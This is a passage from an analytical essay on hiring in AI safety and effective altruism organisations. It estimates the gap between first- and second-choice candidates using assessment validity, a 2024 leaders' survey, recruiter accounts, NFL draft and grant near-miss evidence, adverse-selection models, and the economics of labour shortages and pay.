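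The group at the London School of Economics (LSE) rejected about 60% of its applicants. It interviewed them in groups of four to six, who discussed an article and estimated things like the number of piano tuners in London. Application scores explained about 35% of the variation in fellows' overall performance, and nearly all of that predictive power came from the interview. Applicants who did 1 standard deviation (SD) better in the interview scored 0.74 SDs better in the fellowship's discussions, while scores for written applications did not predict performance in discussions.

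The Yale and LSE results are more alike than they look. When the LSE group measured involvement, as Yale had, its total application scores didn't predict it either. The group could predict only how well people would discuss things, and it did so after watching them in discussion. This fits the finding by Sackett and colleagues that, in ordinary hiring, methods specific to the job tend to predict better than general measures of ability or personality.

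The LSE figures may still be too high. The same small group of facilitators ran the interviews and judged the discussions, so someone who made a good first impression could have benefited twice. Fitting a separate weight to each part of the application also raised the share of performance explained from 35% to 69%, as overfitting would in such a small sample.

### Three hiring rounds

The table applies the formulas to three hypothetical rounds, assuming normally distributed quality and a validity of 0.5. The fellowship example uses numbers from MATS's summer 2026 round but ranks everyone on a single list, which MATS doesn't do.

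| | Average gap in scores | Expected gap in quality | Chance that the higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior role, 8 contenders | 0.57 SD | 0.29 SD | 59% |
| Research post, 300 applicants | 0.32 SD | 0.16 SD | 55% |
| Fellowship, 126 places for 2,203 applicants | 0.004 SD | 0.002 SD | 50% |

The gap is largest for the senior role because there are so few contenders. If their output varies as much as it does in other complex jobs, with a standard deviation of 48% of the average, hiring the runner-up loses 14% of an average contender's output, or a little over three months of work over two years. If output is lognormal with σ = 1, the loss is about half of an average contender's output, or a year of work over the same two years.

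A validity of 0.5 may be too optimistic among contenders. The employer has already used most of what it could learn from their CVs to choose the eight, so it needs new information to separate them. If its final interviews had a validity of only 0.3, the expected gap would fall to 0.17 SDs and the chance of the right order to 55%. The employer would probably learn more by working with each of them for several days.

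If the first choice of 300 applicants for the research post declines, the employer loses about 8% of an average applicant's output, or less than two months of work in two years, assuming the same spread in output. It loses far more through mistakes in ranking the applicants, because its first choice is 1.44 SDs better than the average applicant, while the best person in the pool is 2.88 SDs better. It would therefore gain much more by improving its trial task than by persuading its first choice to accept.

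If only a dozen of the 300 are contenders, the expected gap at the same validity is about 0.26 of the contenders' SD.

For the fellowship, even with perfect assessment, the last person accepted would be only 0.004 SDs better than the first person rejected. With assessment error, the expected gap is half that, and the chance that the last person accepted is the better of the two is 50%, to roughly the nearest tenth of a percentage point. Drawing lots among applicants near the cutoff would do no noticeable harm. MATS describes fine ranking within the top fifth of applicants as "largely guesswork".

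The selection as a whole is still worth doing. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) proves that when the number of places is fixed, reducing the size of the errors never lowers the average quality of the people accepted. With normal distributions, the paper's formula shows that the accepted group's advantage over the average applicant is proportional to validity. Here, the 126 fellows would on average be 1 SD better than the average applicant at a validity of 0.5, and 2 SDs better if the scores were perfect.

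The next 126 people on the list would be 0.69 SDs better than the average applicant. Replacing one fellow at the cutoff with the first person rejected would therefore make practically no difference to the programme, but replacing the whole cohort with the next 126 would make the fellows about 0.32 SDs worse on average.

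## How large do employers say the gap is, and do outcomes agree?

Employers report a much bigger gap than the earlier calculations predict. In a 2024 survey, leaders of effective altruism organisations valued getting their first choice instead of their second at about a third of what the role was worth to them. In the calculations, the runner-up's expected output is only about 8% below the first choice's for a complex job with 100 applicants, lognormal output and a validity of 0.5.

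### The 2024 survey

*Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025) reports the answers of 25 people who attended a meeting mostly for leaders of effective altruism organisations. Moss and Sleegers ran the survey for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Some of the attendees work on AI safety, but many don't.

They asked people to imagine a typical hiring round for a junior post and for a senior one, and to say how much money the organisation would have to receive to be "indifferent about hiring your second most preferred applicant" instead of the first. They also asked how much would make up for not filling the role at all.

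| | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| First choice over second, mean | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| First choice over second, median | $50,000 | $225,000 |
| Filling the role at all, mean | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Mean gap as a share of the role's mean value | 33% | 31% |

On these averages, two first choices are worth about as much as three runners-up. A commenter in SiobhanBall's *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* (2025), a forum discussion started by a job seeker, said this means an employer would be about as happy with its first choice working 68% of full-time hours as with its second choice working full-time, for the same salary. The commenter could believe this of some roles, but not most.

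Answers to each question typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A few large answers pulled the mean gap up to about twice the median. Moss and Sleegers prefer the mean for estimating the total value of many hires, but the typical respondent reported a smaller gap. They also give median ratios of 5 for junior posts and 4 for senior ones, but don't define the ratio precisely. If it is the value of filling the role divided by the gap, the typical gap is a fifth of the role's value for junior posts and a quarter for senior ones.

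It's also unclear whether the reported third is a share of the value of the first choice's work or of the employer's surplus, which is that value minus the cost of employing them. The surplus is what the employer gains compared with leaving the role empty and saving the salary. Suppose the first choice would do work worth $400,000, the runner-up would do work worth $310,000, and either would cost $130,000. Hiring the runner-up instead would reduce the surplus by a third, from $270,000 to $180,000, even though the runner-up's work is worth only 22.5% less.

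Moss and Sleegers seem to assume that respondents didn't subtract the cost of employing someone from their estimates. They note that the median value of a junior second choice, $95,000, is close to what a hire costs, so hiring that person may often not be worthwhile. If respondents had already subtracted the salary, the hire would be well worth making. The questions also didn't specify how long the person would stay.

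#### How far to trust the answers

Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, which also covered funding, outreach and how to divide money between causes. Several said their answers might have changed with more thought, and some found the questions about hires especially hard to understand. The organisers had chosen attendees with a focus on branding and funding, so they may not be typical even among effective altruism organisations. Two respondents wrote afterwards that they had felt rushed, and one, Patrick Gruban, was especially wary of the dollar figures.

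Moss thought confusion was the less likely problem, because earlier surveys with differently worded questions also produced very high values. If the values were misleading, he suspected social desirability, the tendency to give answers that sound good. A leader may not want to say that a colleague was barely better than the next applicant.

The answers don't fit together well either. On average, respondents said that having someone with the potential of a typical junior hire join the effective altruism movement was worth about $2 million over her lifetime. Vasco Grilo, a commenter, pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the gap between first and second choice. Using the published means, if each job she took added only that gap, she would need to hold 23 junior jobs to add $2 million. Moss replied that he would compare her lifetime value with the value of filling a role, which gives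 a more believable ratio of about 5. That comparison assumes the role would otherwise stay empty.

The seven respondents that SiobhanBall gave as one reason to dismiss the survey came from a separate survey, which Rethink Priorities sent to other organisations. Only five of those seven answered the questions about hires, and Moss and Sleegers plotted their answers separately. The means in the table match what 19 round-number answers would give for the junior gap and 18 for the senior gap. That is still a small sample, and some of the attendees worked for the same organisations.

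Earlier surveys produced values of over $1 million for a junior employee and over $7 million for a senior one. Respondents had to imagine losing an existing employee for three years, during which that person couldn't work for anyone else. The figures made no allowance for a replacement, so they are little help in estimating the gap between the first choice and the runner-up.

*Survey results* (2025), a later survey by 80,000 Hours, covered a more relevant group, 38 people running organisations that work on making advanced AI go well. They described whom they planned to hire, how applicants could build their skills and which qualities were hardest to find. The gap between first and second choice isn't among the topics the survey lists.

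### Two recruiters

In November 2023, two recruiters described nearly opposite experiences in the comments on abrahamrowe's *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA* (2023), a forum article about donations. A reader had guessed that if the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the effective altruism community, lost its first-choice candidate over salary, the replacement would usually be indistinguishable from that candidate.

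CEA's main recruiter, Cait_Lion, replied on 13 November that in more than six years of hiring there, she couldn't remember a round in which the top two candidates were indistinguishable. The gap very often seemed large, and her team's current guess was that the first choice might be twice as impactful as the second. CEA had often left a role empty because the gap was so big. Rounds with two similarly exciting candidates were rare.

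abrahamrowe, who hired mostly operations staff at Rethink Priorities, answered the next day that his experience was often the opposite. For non-senior roles, he usually ended up making "a pretty arbitrary choice" between several candidates who all seemed good. On 17 November he added a rough count. Of the last 20 or so roles he had hired for, about 15 had an alternative candidate who seemed worth hiring.

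These accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measure different things. Cait_Lion compared the first choice's expected impact with the second's. The count of 15 in 20 is how often the runner-up was above the hiring bar. A runner-up half as good as the first choice could still be well above the bar, so both recruiters could have described the same round accurately.

The roles also differed. People probably vary less in how well they do operations work than in how well they do research or leadership, and many people outside the field have done similar operations jobs. Amy Labenz, a hiring manager at CEA, wrote that her events team needed an unusual combination of knowledge of effective altruism, ability to get things done and fit with a high-energy culture. In 2015 she took an events job at EAO, which later merged into CEA, and the hiring manager told her the post would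 have stayed empty if she had declined.

Seniority may matter too, but the evidence from these comments is mixed. abrahamrowe thought alternatives were generally easier to find for junior roles, yet both of the more senior roles in his count had suitable runners-up, and the roles without one were junior. Differences between organisations can't fully explain the variation in the gap. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, said the first choice was better by a large margin for some roles he had filled that year.

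abrahamrowe suggested that filtering might explain the difference, because CEA screened operations candidates much more heavily for shared values and cultural fit. A filter like this leaves fewer contenders, which widens the expected gap. If a requirement unrelated to their other abilities removes all but three of twelve normally distributed contenders, the gap grows from 0.51 SDs to 0.85.

Finally, the recruiters may have interpreted similar evidence differently. Suppose two finalists score 84 and 78 on a work test. A recruiter who trusts the test sees a clear winner, while one who thinks different questions could have reversed the order sees an arbitrary choice. abrahamrowe took the second view. He called the evidence from a hiring round relatively weak, and thought it hard to predict years of performance from about ten hours of sample work and interviews.

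Other employers have had experiences closer to CEA's. In *AMA*, Cotra, Hazell and colleagues (2023) took questions about a hiring round for more than 20 positions at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. One staff member said that in earlier rounds, the team often wouldn't have hired anyone if the top one to three candidates had been unavailable, and guessed that the team's bar had been somewhat too high.

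### What employers don't see

All of this testimony is limited because employers rarely see how the people they rejected would have done. The reader who had called CEA's top candidates indistinguishable accepted the correction, but pointed out that employers never deliberately hire their second-best candidate and so never test their ranking. A recruiter could believe for years that the first choice is usually twice as good without learning whether that is true.

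Second choices hired after the first choice declines aren't a fair test of the gap, because an employer may hire the runner-up only when she looks nearly as good as the first choice, and otherwise leave the post empty. Its second-choice hires would then include few weak runners-up.

Respondents to the 2024 survey probably also knew their first choices much better than their second choices. They may have worked with a first choice for two years and seen her do well, while barely remembering the runner-up. This could make the gap look too large. But working with someone can also lower an employer's opinion of them. abrahamrowe was certain that many effective altruism organisations had hired someone who looked far better than the alternative and later had major performance problems.

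Another objection is that an employer might choose someone else if it reran the round with different tasks. The commenter who calculated the 68% figure compared hiring with the SAT, the American university admissions test. The SAT has many well-tested questions, yet a 40 to 45 point difference between two students on a section scored from 200 to 800 is within the normal range of measurement error. The commenter doubted that most hiring processes are as reliable. If five reruns would produce three or four different winners, the winner of any one round is unlikely to be far better than the runner-up.

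The formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how often the top two of 100 applicants would swap places if the process were rerun. They would swap in about 30% of reruns if scores from two runs had a correlation of 0.9, about the reliability the commenter gave for the SAT, and in about 44% if the correlation were 0.5.

Another commenter defended long hiring rounds, noting that the survey compares an employer's top two candidates after it has carefully evaluated everyone. Without that evaluation, the employer might have hired its tenth choice or someone worse, so the benefit of evaluating carefully could be much larger than the gap between first and second. Colleagues might also lose more than 60 hours a year to even a slightly worse hire.

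If a careful evaluation has a validity of 0.5, the top scorer of 100 applicants is 1.25 SDs better than average. An employer that relied on an unstructured interview would get someone only 0.48 SDs better than average. The difference of 0.78 SDs is more than four times the expected gap between the careful employer's first and second choice. This is a good reason to evaluate applicants carefully, but it doesn't justify rejecting a careful evaluation's runner-up.

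### What a gap of a third would require

If the survey respondents meant that the runner-up would do about a third less work, output has to be very unequal. With 100 applicants, a bell curve can't produce an expected gap that large unless the average applicant's output is negative. Otherwise, the expected gap is at most about 14% of the best candidate's expected output, whatever the standard deviation.

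The table shows how far the runner-up's expected output would be behind the first choice's if output were lognormally distributed, using the earlier σ values for complex jobs and for physicists. The rows for eight contenders treat them as a separate population with the same spread.

| | Complex jobs (σ = 0.46) | Physicists (σ = 0.74) | σ needed for a gap of 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 applicants, no error | 16% | 25% | 0.95 |
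| 100 applicants, validity 0.5 | 8% | 13% | 1.9 |
| 8 contenders, no error | 24% | 37% | 0.63 |
| 8 contenders, validity 0.5 | 13% | 20% | 1.26 |

With 100 applicants and a validity of 0.5, a gap of about a third requires a σ of 1.9. Someone at the 90th percentile would then produce about 130 times as much as someone at the 10th. With eight contenders, the ratio would be about 25, still far more than the studies of complex jobs suggest.

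The rows without error may explain the reported figure better. They show the gap an employer would report if it took its scores at face value. With eight contenders, the gap is 24% to 37%, and the survey's figure is in the middle of that range. So the respondents could have been describing ordinary differences between a handful of finalists, without allowing for the chance that their favourite's lead was partly luck.

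Respondents may also have meant a third of the surplus after costs. With eight contenders, a validity of 0.5 and the physicists' spread, the runner-up's expected output is 20% lower than the first choice's. To match the junior figures, respondents would have had to subtract about $170,000 in costs, which is plausible for a year or two of employment. With the spread of ordinary complex jobs, they would have had to subtract about $410,000, which would require a much longer period of employment.

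Cait_Lion's guess that the first choice might be twice as impactful implies an even bigger gap. If an employer ranked three contenders without error and their output varied as much as the physicists', the best would produce 1.9 times as much as the second on average. At a validity of 0.5, σ would have to be nearly 1.6 for the average to match her guess. She could easily be right about some of CEA's rounds, since gaps vary so much between rounds, but a twofold gap would be surprising as an average.

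### The NFL draft

Professional sport is one of the few fields where employers can see how the people they didn't choose perform. Teams in the National Football League (NFL), the top American football league, take turns picking new players, mostly from universities, in an annual draft. *The Loser's Curse* (Massey and Thaler, 2013) found that, across all positions and rounds, a player turned out better than the next one picked at the same position 52% of the time, by measures such as the number of games he started.

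A decent selection process could produce this figure, so it is weak evidence that the teams judge players badly. The median distance between two players picked at the same position was seven places, and most such pairs are in the middle or lower part of the draft, where neighbouring picks differ little. Suppose teams pick 250 players in order of their scores, and scores and later performance both follow bell curves. If the validity among those players is 0.5, each will do better than the player picked seven places later about 52% of the time. Raising the validity to 0.7 increases this only to about 54%.

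The same calculation gives the first pick a 65% chance of doing better than the eighth. So the 52% figure applies better to two people near the cutoff for a large fellowship than to an employer's clear favourite for a single post.

Teams can trade their places in the queue, and these trades are better evidence of overconfidence. Massey and Thaler used trades from 1983 to 2008 to estimate that teams valued the tenth pick only about half as much as the first. Players picked earlier did perform better on average, but not by enough to justify this difference.

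To show this, the two economists estimated the value of each player's performance from what teams paid experienced players with similar records, then subtracted the player's actual pay. The average surplus was about $1.02 million a year for first-round draft picks and $1.17 million for second-round picks. In their first five years, first-round picks started no games in 15.3% of seasons and made the Pro Bowl, the league's all-star game, in 12.8%.

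Massey and Thaler suggest several psychological reasons for the high prices, and some of them apply to hiring too. People make predictions more extreme than their evidence justifies, and more information tends to increase their confidence. A manager who has spent three days working with a finalist may therefore become more certain about her without becoming much more accurate. Scouts also have a professional reason not to admit that they can't separate the good from the great, since teams pay them to do it. They predicted exceptional careers too often, and their ratings of the players they expected to become superstars had no relation to performance.

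*The Winner of the NFL Draft is Not Necessarily Cursed* (2024) defends the high value teams place on early picks. A player's chance of becoming elite falls much more steeply through the draft than his average performance does. If elite players have an outsize effect on winning championships, it can be rational to give up far more for an early pick. The paper finds that teams do not give up too much for early picks when they want an elite quarterback, the position that directs the attack.

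AI safety employers could make the same argument if they care mostly about rare, exceptional work. With 100 applicants, normally distributed quality and a validity of 0.5, the second choice's expected quality is only 0.18 SDs lower than the first's. But the second choice has about a 1.3% chance of being more than 3 SDs above the average applicant, compared with 2.2% for the first. Either hire would probably fall below that level, but an employer that valued only people above it would be about 40% less likely to get one by hiring the second choice.

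Massey and Thaler had tested a version of this defence, and their results held when they doubled the value of the league's top seven or so players each season. They also found that a team could trade an early pick for several later ones without reducing its chance of getting a star. An employer with one vacancy can't exchange its first choice for two runners-up, so the argument about rare talent is stronger for that employer than for a football team.

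In other ways, football teams should find it easier than AI safety employers to pick the best candidate. Teams have watched candidates play the same game for years and give them two days of tests, while AI safety employers usually have much less evidence. Teams may also give early picks more chances to play, which would raise the 52%. On the other hand, drafted players have all come through years of selection, while candidates for an AI safety post may differ much more in how well they suit it. The next player picked is also usually another team's choice, so he may not have been the first team's second choice.

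### Near misses for research grants

Research is closer to most AI safety work, and funders' decisions provide a similar comparison. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares the later careers of junior scientists who narrowly won a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health with those of junior scientists who narrowly missed one.

A near miss raised a scientist's chance of permanently leaving the agency's funding system by more than 10 percentage points. But in the longer run, the near-miss scientists who stayed did better than the narrow winners. This could be partly because the weaker ones had left, but the three researchers concluded that this didn't explain the whole difference and that the setback itself seemed to have helped those who persevered.

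This applies fairly well to a fellowship with a hundred places, where applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be almost equally good. Organisers have little reason to treat someone who narrowly missed out as a weaker candidate when she applies elsewhere. They should worry more that the rejection will make her give up on the field.

The grant evidence applies less well to hiring for a single job. The grant applicants were close together because they were near a cutoff in a large pool, while the best of eight contenders may be well ahead of the second. The near-miss scientists had also changed since the decision, so their later success doesn't show that they would have done better with the grant. An employer whose first choice declines needs to know how the runner-up would do in the job now.

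## Why can a role draw hundreds of applicants and still be hard to fill?

A role can draw hundreds of applicants and stay unfilled if hardly any of them meet the employer's standard. Suppose one applicant in 200 meets it. A round of 300 applicants then includes 1.5 suitable people on average. The chance that none of the 300 is suitable is 0.995^300, or 22%, and the chance that exactly one is suitable is 300 × 0.005 × 0.995^299, or 34%. So in 56% of rounds, the employer finds at most one person it would want to hire.

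Among hiring rounds that produce anyone suitable, 43% produce exactly one such person. If that person declines, the employer has no second choice and the post stays empty. The Rethink Priorities recruiter who recalled a hireable alternative for about 15 of the last 20 roles probably did better. By the same arithmetic, that fits an average of about 2.3 suitable applicants per round.

### How a bar gets so high

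A few ordinary requirements can together rule out all but one applicant in 200. If a job has three requirements, each met by 17% of applicants independently of the others, only 0.5% meet all three. Dropping one requirement raises the number of suitable people among 300 applicants from 1.5 to nearly nine.

Poor assessment can have the same effect, because the employer applies its bar to an applicant's expected quality, given what it knows. Suppose quality and scores follow bell curves, and the employer wants someone whose expected quality is at least 1.29 SDs above the average applicant's. The less valid the scores are, the higher an applicant must score to meet that bar.

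| Validity | Score needed, in SDs above average | Applicants out of 300 who clear the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 30 |

About 30 of the 300 applicants are that good, whatever the validity. At a validity of 0.5, the employer can be confident enough to hire only one or two of them. It would need 2,000 applications to find ten, but if a trial task raised validity to 0.7, the employer would find ten among the 300 it already has.

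An empty post may be only a small loss to the employer. Someone exactly at the bar is, by definition, worth no more than an empty post. If scores follow a bell curve, people who clear a one-in-200 bar exceed it by an average of only 0.32 SDs in score. At a validity of 0.5, that means 0.16 SDs in expected quality, about the same as the expected gap between the first and second choice among 300 applicants.

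Leaders of effective altruism organisations put the loss much higher in the 2024 survey. Their average answers imply that the second choice for a junior post was worth about $183,000 more to them than leaving the post empty. These leaders were describing rounds with more than one suitable applicant. An organisation that gives answers like these but leaves a post empty when its first choice declines has set its hiring bar too high by its own figures.

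### Who applies and whom employers want

Applicants often lack the skills or background that employers struggle to find. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that the 38 leaders of AI safety organisations surveyed by 80,000 Hours had trouble finding great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Over a billion people speak Mandarin and hundreds of millions are European citizens, so these employers are short of Mandarin speakers and European citizens who also know about AI safety.

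The list records opinions, and Barnes doesn't say how many of the 38 respondents mentioned each role, such as chief of staff, or whether they had vacancies for it. Several respondents also thought that, outside technical research, one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course or fellowship could be enough to get hired. If so, people could fill many of these gaps within a few years.

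Non-research vacancies in AI safety often attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements, according to *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (2026), an article about people who manage programmes, run organisations or build up the field. Those requirements are strong commitment to the mission, meaningful knowledge of AI safety, and general competence. Research vacancies, by contrast, often attract dozens of qualified applicants.

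The range of zero to five roughly matches the one-in-200 example, since more than 99% of rounds with 300 applications would fall within it. The range comes from experience of running programmes and hiring, and from conversations with about 30 senior leaders, rather than from hiring records. The article doesn't identify the organisations. In it, the people describing the gap also announce a new programme, run by Kairos and Constellation, to train generalists to fill it.

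The article compares the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected from research programmes in 2026 with around 300 from about seven programmes for other kinds of work. It estimates that the existing workforce has roughly the same ratio, with a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. The fellowship numbers alone therefore don't show that generalists are scarcer relative to the jobs available.

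Some non-research jobs are easier to fill from outside the field. Accountants, lawyers and human resources staff can usually do good work without knowing much about AI safety. The article argues that a programme manager needs more background, because she has to recognise which opportunities matter. One commenter had also struggled with outside hires, and found many of the best staff by watching which volunteers got things done.

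Applicants' experience can also be a poor match for the role. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, an article based on a handful of interviews with AI safety organisations, describes plenty of motivated junior people and a shortage of experienced ones. Several interviewees thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, but that the judgement senior roles require takes years to develop. This conflicts with the view that outsiders lack essential background, though the two views may partly be about different jobs.

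If the interviewees are right, experienced outsiders should be in demand. But a commenter who runs a career bootcamp was surprised by the claimed shortage and asked for an introduction to the employers, because relatively large numbers of accomplished professionals, many of them generalists, were looking for this kind of work through the bootcamp. Some of the shortage may therefore exist because employers and candidates haven't found each other, though nobody had yet tested whether those employers would want the bootcamp's participants.

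Location and eligibility rules narrow the pool further. Many policy jobs require someone to live in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance, so even excellent applicants can be ruled out.

### Why applicants can be weaker than the profession

Strong candidates stop applying once they have jobs, while weaker candidates keep applying. Suppose 1,000 people start looking for research posts, 200 of them strong and 800 weak. The strong ones find a job after three applications on average, and the weak ones give up after thirty. Together they send 24,600 applications, but only 600 of these, or 2.4%, come from strong candidates. An employer who received 300 applications would get about seven from strong candidates, whereas a random sample of 300 job seekers would include about 60.

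Economists call this adverse selection. It can make an employer think a profession has very few good people when most of the good ones aren't looking for a job.

In MATS's summer 2026 round, mentors ranked returning applicants more than twice as often as first-time applicants, the opposite of what adverse selection would predict. Adverse selection is more likely where strong candidates find jobs quickly, which may not be true of junior researchers competing for a few hundred places.

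Board, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Sadzik (2026), in *Recruiting Talent*, model adverse selection across a whole labour market. Every worker is either talented or untalented, and every employer has one vacancy. The employer tests applicants in random order and hires the first who passes. Talented people always pass, and the test catches an untalented person with probability p. If a share q of the pool is talented, the share of applicants who would pass is 1 − (1 − q)p. The chance that the person hired is talented is therefore:

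λ = q / (1 − (1 − q)p)

Workers in the model care only about pay, so the employer that pays most chooses first. Everyone it doesn't hire applies to the next-highest payer, and so on. No employer knows how an applicant did in earlier tests. Each employer hires someone more likely to be talented than the average applicant, so the pool gets steadily worse.

The table works through an example with 1,000 workers, 200 of them talented, and tests that catch 70% of untalented people.

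| People already hired | Talented share of those still looking | Chance that the next hire is talented |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 45% |
| 250 | 13% | 34% |
| 500 | 7% | 19% |
| 750 | 2% | 5% |

After 500 hires, an employer that tests its applicants does no better than one that picks at random from the original 1,000. In UCLA Anderson Review's *Google Says to Hire the Best, but Suppose You Can't?*, Board compares this position to being downstream from a really good fisherman.

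Some posts stay empty once hiring has a cost. Suppose employers would rather leave a post empty than accept less than a 30% chance that the person they hire is talented. They would stop after about 320 hires, with about 680 people still looking. The remaining employers would be right that hiring from this pool wasn't worthwhile, even though 77 talented people in it could do the job.

If all employers used a single shared test instead, 440 people would pass, including all 200 talented ones. With enough vacancies, employers would hire all 440, because each would have a 45% chance of being talented. Board and colleagues find that shared information is better for the market as a whole, since an untalented person can't keep retaking the test with new employers. But in their model talented people never fail, whereas a real shared test would sometimes shut a good candidate out of every job.

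The three economists also show that when talented people are scarce enough, the employers with the best tests pay the most and choose first. For a given number of hires, this order brings the fewest talented people into the industry. More talented people would get in if the employers with poor tests chose first, because they would leave more of them for the others to find.

Companies pay the most in AI safety, so under the model, nonprofits would choose from the people companies haven't hired. That conclusion is weaker because some people prefer a nonprofit or a government institute even at much lower pay, since they care about what their employer does, and because companies' tests may be too poor to remove many of the best people from the pool. If tests in the example screened out only 30% of untalented people, the talented share of the pool would fall only from 20% to 18% after 250 hires.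 It would therefore be inconsistent for an employer to believe both that hiring tests are barely better than chance and that its rivals have already hired all the good people.

### What economists mean by a shortage

An employer that can't find anyone suitable at $90,000 might find several people at $150,000, so economists define a shortage at a particular level of pay. *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?* (Veneri, 1999) describes a shortage as demand for workers exceeding the supply of people who are qualified, available and willing to do the job at the going wage.

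She also distinguishes a lack of people from a lack of people of the calibre an employer is used to. Employers come to expect this standard when many good candidates are available. When the market tightens, they may have to pay more or hire someone less than ideal. The employer sees a shortage, but an economist may doubt there is one if a qualified person fills the job.

If pay can rise freely, a shortage should end on its own, because higher pay attracts more people and leads employers to cut posts. Yet by 1959, American employers had complained for years that they couldn't find enough engineers and scientists. To explain this, Arrow and Capron argued in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959) that a shortage can last if demand keeps growing and pay is slow to catch up. Pay lags because employers take time to notice the problem and agree to pay more, and workers take time to hear about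 the better offers.

Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, works out the mathematics. In a single market, let X be the number of vacancies that employers can't fill at current pay. Growing demand adds e vacancies a year. Employers raise pay at a rate of k dollars a year for each vacancy, and each extra dollar of pay closes m vacancies. Then:

change in X per year = e − m × k × X

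Vacancies settle at e/(mk), the level at which rising pay closes them as fast as growing demand creates them. Pay then rises by e/m dollars a year.

Suppose demand adds 60 vacancies a year, an extra $10,000 in pay closes 60, and employers raise pay by $10,000 a year for every 100 vacancies. The market settles at 100 vacancies, with pay rising by $10,000 a year. If employers raise pay by only $5,000 a year for every 100 vacancies, the market settles at 200 vacancies, with pay still rising by $10,000 a year. If they never raise pay, vacancies grow by 60 every year.

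A lasting shortage of this kind should come with rising pay. If posts stay empty for years at the same salary, the employer either can't pay more or doesn't think a better applicant is worth the money. Veneri gives the example of American schools that had to pay all teachers on the same scale and so couldn't compete for mathematics graduates.

Rising pay doesn't prove a shortage, though. Veneri looked for occupations with much faster than average growth in employment and pay, and well below average unemployment, between 1992 and 1997. Only 7 of 68 qualified. One was special education teachers, whose pay rose 24%, compared with 13% for all workers. Schools had also reported shortages of them. For the other six, which included airline pilots and management analysts, she found little or no other evidence of a shortage.

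### Pay at companies and nonprofits

AI companies have raised pay. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* gives estimates of $345,000 in staff costs per employee at DeepMind after Google bought it in 2014, up to $500,000 for top staff by 2017, and more than $700,000 for top software engineers around 2023. These figures cover different groups, so they don't give a growth rate. More recently, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). Such pay is consistent with a shortage of leading AI researchers, but none of these figures are for safety researchers in particular.

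As with chief executives, pay at the top can be very high even when the second choice is only slightly worse. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that annual pay ranges from around $50,000 for postdoctoral researchers to over $30 million for the most sought-after people at companies. It argues that a small edge can be worth that much when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly weaker people can't replace her.

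Its example is a company with enough computing power for ten large experiments. A star researcher gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher gets useful insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to find the same two insights. If hundreds of millions of people use the company's product, the third insight may be worth a lot of money.

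Companies' demand for researchers can also cause a shortage at nonprofits that aren't growing. Arrow considered linked markets, in which higher pay for one kind of work draws people away from others, and found that pay has to rise even in markets where demand hasn't grown. A nonprofit that offers the same salary as three years ago may therefore attract weaker applicants for the same job.

There is much less evidence on nonprofits' own pay. Some people in the effective altruism movement argue that those who want to work for a nonprofit will accept 60% of the market rate as readily as 90%, so paying more won't attract many more of them. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* argues against treating low pay as a test of commitment. It cites an observation by the charity evaluator GiveWell that some people need substantially more money than others even when they believe in the mission.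 If so, low salaries shrink the pool of candidates and change who is in it.

The length of funding matters as well as pay. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* points out that charitable grants often last only a year, while startups usually raise enough money for 18 to 24 months. A recent graduate may accept a year of uncertain funding more readily than someone with a mortgage and children. Employers offering one-year contracts may therefore find plenty of junior applicants and few senior ones, a pattern many of them report.

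An organisation can struggle to fill a post and still have a sensible reason not to raise pay. Respondents to the 2024 survey valued filling a senior post at $1.45 million on average. At that value, an organisation should be willing to pay an extra $100,000 over the period of employment if this raised its chance of filling the post by 7 percentage points. But existing staff may resent a new colleague who earns much more than they do, and giving everyone at a nonprofit of fifteen people the same increase would cost $1.5 million, more than the post is worth.

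### When a claim of shortage may be wrong

Employers can exaggerate shortages. In a 2011 survey sponsored by an American manufacturers' association, 74% of firms agreed that a lack of skilled production workers had significantly held back their expansion or productivity. When the researchers Osterman and Weaver surveyed manufacturers in 2012 and 2013, only 16% agreed that this lack was a major obstacle to financial success. The second question described a more serious problem, which may explain some of the difference. But pay for these workers hadn't been rising, and in a real shortage it should have been.

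People who describe shortages in AI safety often have something to gain. Training programmes need funders to believe that the field lacks trained people, and careers advisers need readers to believe that their applications matter. They may still be right, and they talk to more employers than almost anyone else, but their reports are weaker evidence than hiring records would be.

Some employers may also dismiss suitable people because they seem unfamiliar. One commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* had heard from several people trying to move into the field that others saw professionals like them as "too rigid and rule-bound". The same commenter complained that many jobs favour startup experience even though people can learn the same skills elsewhere. Another blamed a lack of specialist recruiters. Like the employers, these commenters have an interest in how the question is answered.

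A vacancy that stays open for months isn't good evidence of a shortage either. Board and colleagues cite research in which 76% of vacancies went to someone who had applied within a period of about two weeks. For most of the time a post is open, the employer may already have the application of the person it will hire.

An employer's response to an empty post is more informative. Veneri notes that employers usually try the cheapest remedies first, such as advertising more widely. They may then ask staff to work overtime, reorganise the work, or accept less qualified people and train them. During a shortage of nurses in the late 1980s, American hospitals gave more of the work to nursing aides. An AI safety employer that has tried none of these may not need the person very badly, or its supervisors may not have time to train someone.

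The explanations predict different things, and several could be true of the same employer.

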